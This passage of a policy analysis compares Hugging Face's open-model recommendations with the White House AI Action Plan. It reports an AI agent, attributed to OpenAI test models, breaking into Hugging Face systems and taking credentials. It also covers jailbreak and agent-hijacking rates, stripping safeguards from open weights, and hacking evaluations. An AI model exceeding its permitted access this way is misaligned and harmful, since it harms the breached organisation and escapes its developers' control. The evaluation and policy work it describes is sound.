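Hugging Face and the White House were much closer on evaluation. Hugging Face asked the government to train agencies to evaluate the AI systems they buy, and the White House told NIST to publish guidelines for agencies to run their own evaluations. Hugging Face also wanted tests that reflect the variety of real uses, and the White House recommended investing in testbeds where researchers can try systems in realistic settings, in fields including farming, transport and healthcare.

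Hugging Face and the White House also had similar ideas about expertise. Hugging Face wanted agencies to share their AI specialists' knowledge, and the Action Plan includes a programme for lending data scientists and software engineers to agencies that need them. Hugging Face also wanted NIST to do more to bring experts together. The White House asked CAISI to hold meetings for agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and asked the Commerce Department to convene a NIST AI Consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI.

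Hugging Face asked for partnerships between government and AI developers to have "an explicit mandate to prioritize open evaluation data and tooling". It argued that developers' private tests are hard to compare and get little scrutiny. The Action Plan does not include this mandate.

Hugging Face's own work shows why open test data can be valuable. While building OlympicCoder, its researchers found that seven solutions that had passed all the public tests for their problems failed when submitted to the contest website, which has a fuller set. The researchers then switched to the informatics olympiad because its organisers publish the complete tests, so anyone can repeat the grading.

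But in the results from CAISI and Artificial Analysis, open models looked weaker on questions that nobody could train on. A sensible compromise would be to publish the methods and grading software but have a public body such as CAISI keep some of the questions secret. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 already combined public tests in maths and science with private ones in programming and security. Open weights also helped, because CAISI could download the model from Hugging Face and run it on its own servers, whereas it had to test the American closed models through their developers' online services.

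Hugging Face and the White House disagreed most clearly about NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. Hugging Face praised the framework for identifying research questions that matter for secure AI, and credited it with shaping the company's tools for documenting and evaluating models. Four months later, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

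That instruction could also affect Hugging Face's request on efficiency, which cited the framework's advice on resource use to support choosing the most efficient tool. The White House named climate change but not energy use, so NIST could keep that advice, or could cut it if it reads the instruction broadly. The framework is voluntary, so companies can keep using the original text.

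## Security through openness

Hugging Face's third recommendation was to make AI more secure by making it more open. Although attackers can download an open model as easily as anyone else, Hugging Face reasoned from ordinary software, much of which is open source and has had decades of scrutiny. It wrote that AI systems "remain first and foremost digital information systems", so the people who secure them should start from what cybersecurity specialists already know.

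### Four claims about security

The company made four separate claims, and only one of them needs a fully open model.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Auditors can investigate a model deeply enough to certify it for critical uses | A fully open model, with its training data |
| Organisations can train their own models in an environment they control | Open training tools and methods, plus computing power |
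| Organisations can run a model on machines cut off from the internet | Open weights, or a closed developer willing to install its model on the customer's machines |
| Documentation can reveal risky components, as a software bill of materials does | Documentation, which closed developers can also publish |

The claim about certification is the most ambitious. An auditor who has the training data can search it for material that an attacker planted, but the data may run to trillions of words, and a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a well-behaved model. The White House conceded in the Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", so auditors would still have to test the model itself. Few models come with the training data that such an audit needs. OLMo 2 does, but the leading Chinese open-weight models don't.

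Training a model in-house gives an organisation control over the data from the start. Most organisations can't afford that, so they would adapt an existing open model and inherit whatever its developer had put into it.

Running a model on a disconnected machine is more practical and keeps sensitive data in-house. Hugging Face also specified "secure formats", files that hold only numbers and can't run hidden code when someone opens them. Neither precaution removes a backdoor, a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. A disconnected model with a backdoor could not send secrets to an attacker, but it could still give users wrong answers.

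A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that when somebody finds a flaw in one, users can check whether their software contains it. Hugging Face wanted model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and intended uses, to serve a similar purpose. Users of AI models need such records. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, warned that companies can adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A business that learned of a problem in the original model might not know that its own software used it.

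A list of ingredients is less informative for a model than for a program, though. A known flaw in a software component usually has the same effect on every program that uses it, but it is hard to tell how one dataset affected a model.

Hugging Face's four requests followed from these claims:

- documentation standards that give anyone using AI for security-related work enough information to spot risks;
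- government capacity to build its own systems for particular purposes, where general commercial products might put information at risk;
- the evaluation partnerships described in the previous section;
- continued attention to the security of the software and data transfers that AI depends on, using the experience of securing open-source systems.

None of these would make a company release a model, and the requests on documentation and cybersecurity would help closed systems just as much.

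### Why a release is permanent

The comparison with open-source software does not hold for misuse. When maintainers find a flaw in a program, they publish a corrected version, and users install it because they want to be protected. Someone who uses a model to break into computers does not want a safer version and will keep the old one.

A closed developer has other ways to respond, such as monitoring requests, closing accounts, adding filters or withdrawing the model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. For models with dangerous abilities, it called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

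Developers train open models to refuse harmful requests. But the refusals come from the same weights as everything else the model does, so people can change them with further training or by editing the weights directly. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. CAISI likewise said that people who run the Chinese model GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist clever wording.

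Hugging Face's submission did not address misuse. That omission was easier to defend in March 2025 than it would be now, because models were much weaker at hacking then. Still, the submission's account of security covered the people who deploy a model but not the people others might attack with it.

Hugging Face gave a fuller answer in July 2026, when it joined 31 other companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, in signing a statement supporting open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace. They replied mainly that attackers increasingly use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks. They also argued that relying on a few closed models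 creates single points of failure.

Hedlin adds that if America banned its own open models, the Chinese ones would remain available everywhere and spread further. This is a good argument against banning models that only match what people can already download. It is weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. While only closed models have that ability, their developers can give defenders a head start, but publishing an open model's weights ends that head start.

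Researchers are also looking for safeguards that survive modification. One approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this by training models from scratch without text related to biological threats. The models resisted substantial further training meant to restore the knowledge, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering will probably work less well for hacking, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it.

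### The July 2026 intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into part of the company's systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered the public models or datasets. The company didn't yet know which model was behind the attack, or whether it was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any.

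Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the intrusion at Hugging Face to a combination of models it had been testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released. Closed weights therefore did not protect Hugging Face, since OpenAI itself had failed to contain its models.

To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading models through their developers' online services, but the services' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days. The attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, never left the company's systems.

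This strongly supports the claim about local control. Hugging Face had a model that no supplier could switch off or restrict, and it could use that model on data too sensitive to send elsewhere. It advised other organisations to choose and check such a model before they need one. Smaller organisations may lack the hardware to follow that advice.

Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Registration might have prevented the refusals, but the logs would still have gone to an outside company.

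The incident does not show that openness makes a platform secure. The attack began with a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's business depends on accepting files from the public. The company described data processing as the point where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". The analysis also did not require a fully open model, since GLM-5.2 is released without its training data.

Hugging Face added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This caveat matters because a model that readily handles attack code for a defender will often do the same for an attacker. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), and the model refused none of them.

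### The Action Plan and CAISI's tests

The section on open models in the White House's Action Plan names no risks. The plan covers risks elsewhere, distinguishing models mainly by how advanced they are and which country they come from. It tells CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to examine models from America's adversaries for backdoors, other malicious behaviour and foreign influence.

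The White House came closest to Hugging Face's requests on cybersecurity. It wanted existing federal plans for responding to cyber incidents to cover AI, and it wanted agencies to share information about AI vulnerabilities with companies through existing channels. It also planned a new centre for sharing warnings about threats to critical infrastructure, and supported "secure-by-design" AI, an approach Hugging Face had recommended by name.

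The White House's proposals partly matched Hugging Face's on government systems. Agencies would be free to customise models, but the White House did not propose that they build their own. It set no general documentation standard, and the nearest equivalent was a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presents the results of CAISI's first major evaluation of Chinese models, which was published in September 2025 and covered three DeepSeek models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

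The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the findings to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His department plainly wanted to promote American products, but CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. In July it reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2.

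We also can't infer much about open models in general from DeepSeek's weak safeguards. The American models in the evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes. A careful developer can make an open model that resists malicious prompts, but can't stop others from modifying its weights.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. One test measured how far a model could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Another had the model attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The scores below come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the American exploit score, which comes from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US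 rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit development | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The most serious outcome in the browser test is that the attacker can run any code they like. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the leading American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

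The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, to measure the models' full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger closed model.

### How much warning defenders get

UK AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In July 2026 it estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.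 UK AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it used fewer tests.

Attacks using open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

UK AISI did not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models had made in April 2026, but a sign that they might came within weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence.

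In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The House Homeland Security Committee, which describes this finding, concluded that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lead in cybersecurity. The unnamed developer competes with Z.ai, so its report warrants some caution, but five months is within UK AISI's range. Many organisations would struggle to repair all their important systems in that time.

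Attackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. The committee cites public reports that they used an open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If they were using DeepSeek's online service, the company could have closed their account, but it had no such control if they had downloaded the weights.

### Rules for open models

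The Trump administration has so far been reluctant to restrict open models. After an executive order on catastrophic AI risks in June 2026, it drew up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models for cybersecurity risks. On 5 August, POLITICO reported that the framework would not apply to open-source or open-weight models, citing three people familiar with the policy (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The White House had not published the framework by then.

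An exemption for open models made some sense while they were well behind closed ones. But testing before release matters more for an open model, because a developer can correct a closed one afterward. Z.ai showed that such testing is possible when it let selected security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. A voluntary review of a few weeks would be a small burden on open developers and would not give the government a veto.

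The industry is more divided than the July statement suggests. *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026) places the statement within a growing debate over regulation. OpenAI signed the statement, but on 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art.

Concern in Congress is mostly about China. The House committees found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, and that America has no competitive alternative at the price and performance those businesses want. Their first recommendations are to build an American alternative and find out which models are in use. Hugging Face had asked in March 2025 for public support for open models and for better documentation.

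Hedlin proposes a way to build that alternative while accounting for misuse. The government would promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. Hugging Face's own request for public computing had no safety condition.

On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It argued that businesses across the economy benefit from these models, partly through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). The group's members can keep using models they have already downloaded whatever Congress decides, so new rules would mainly affect future releases.
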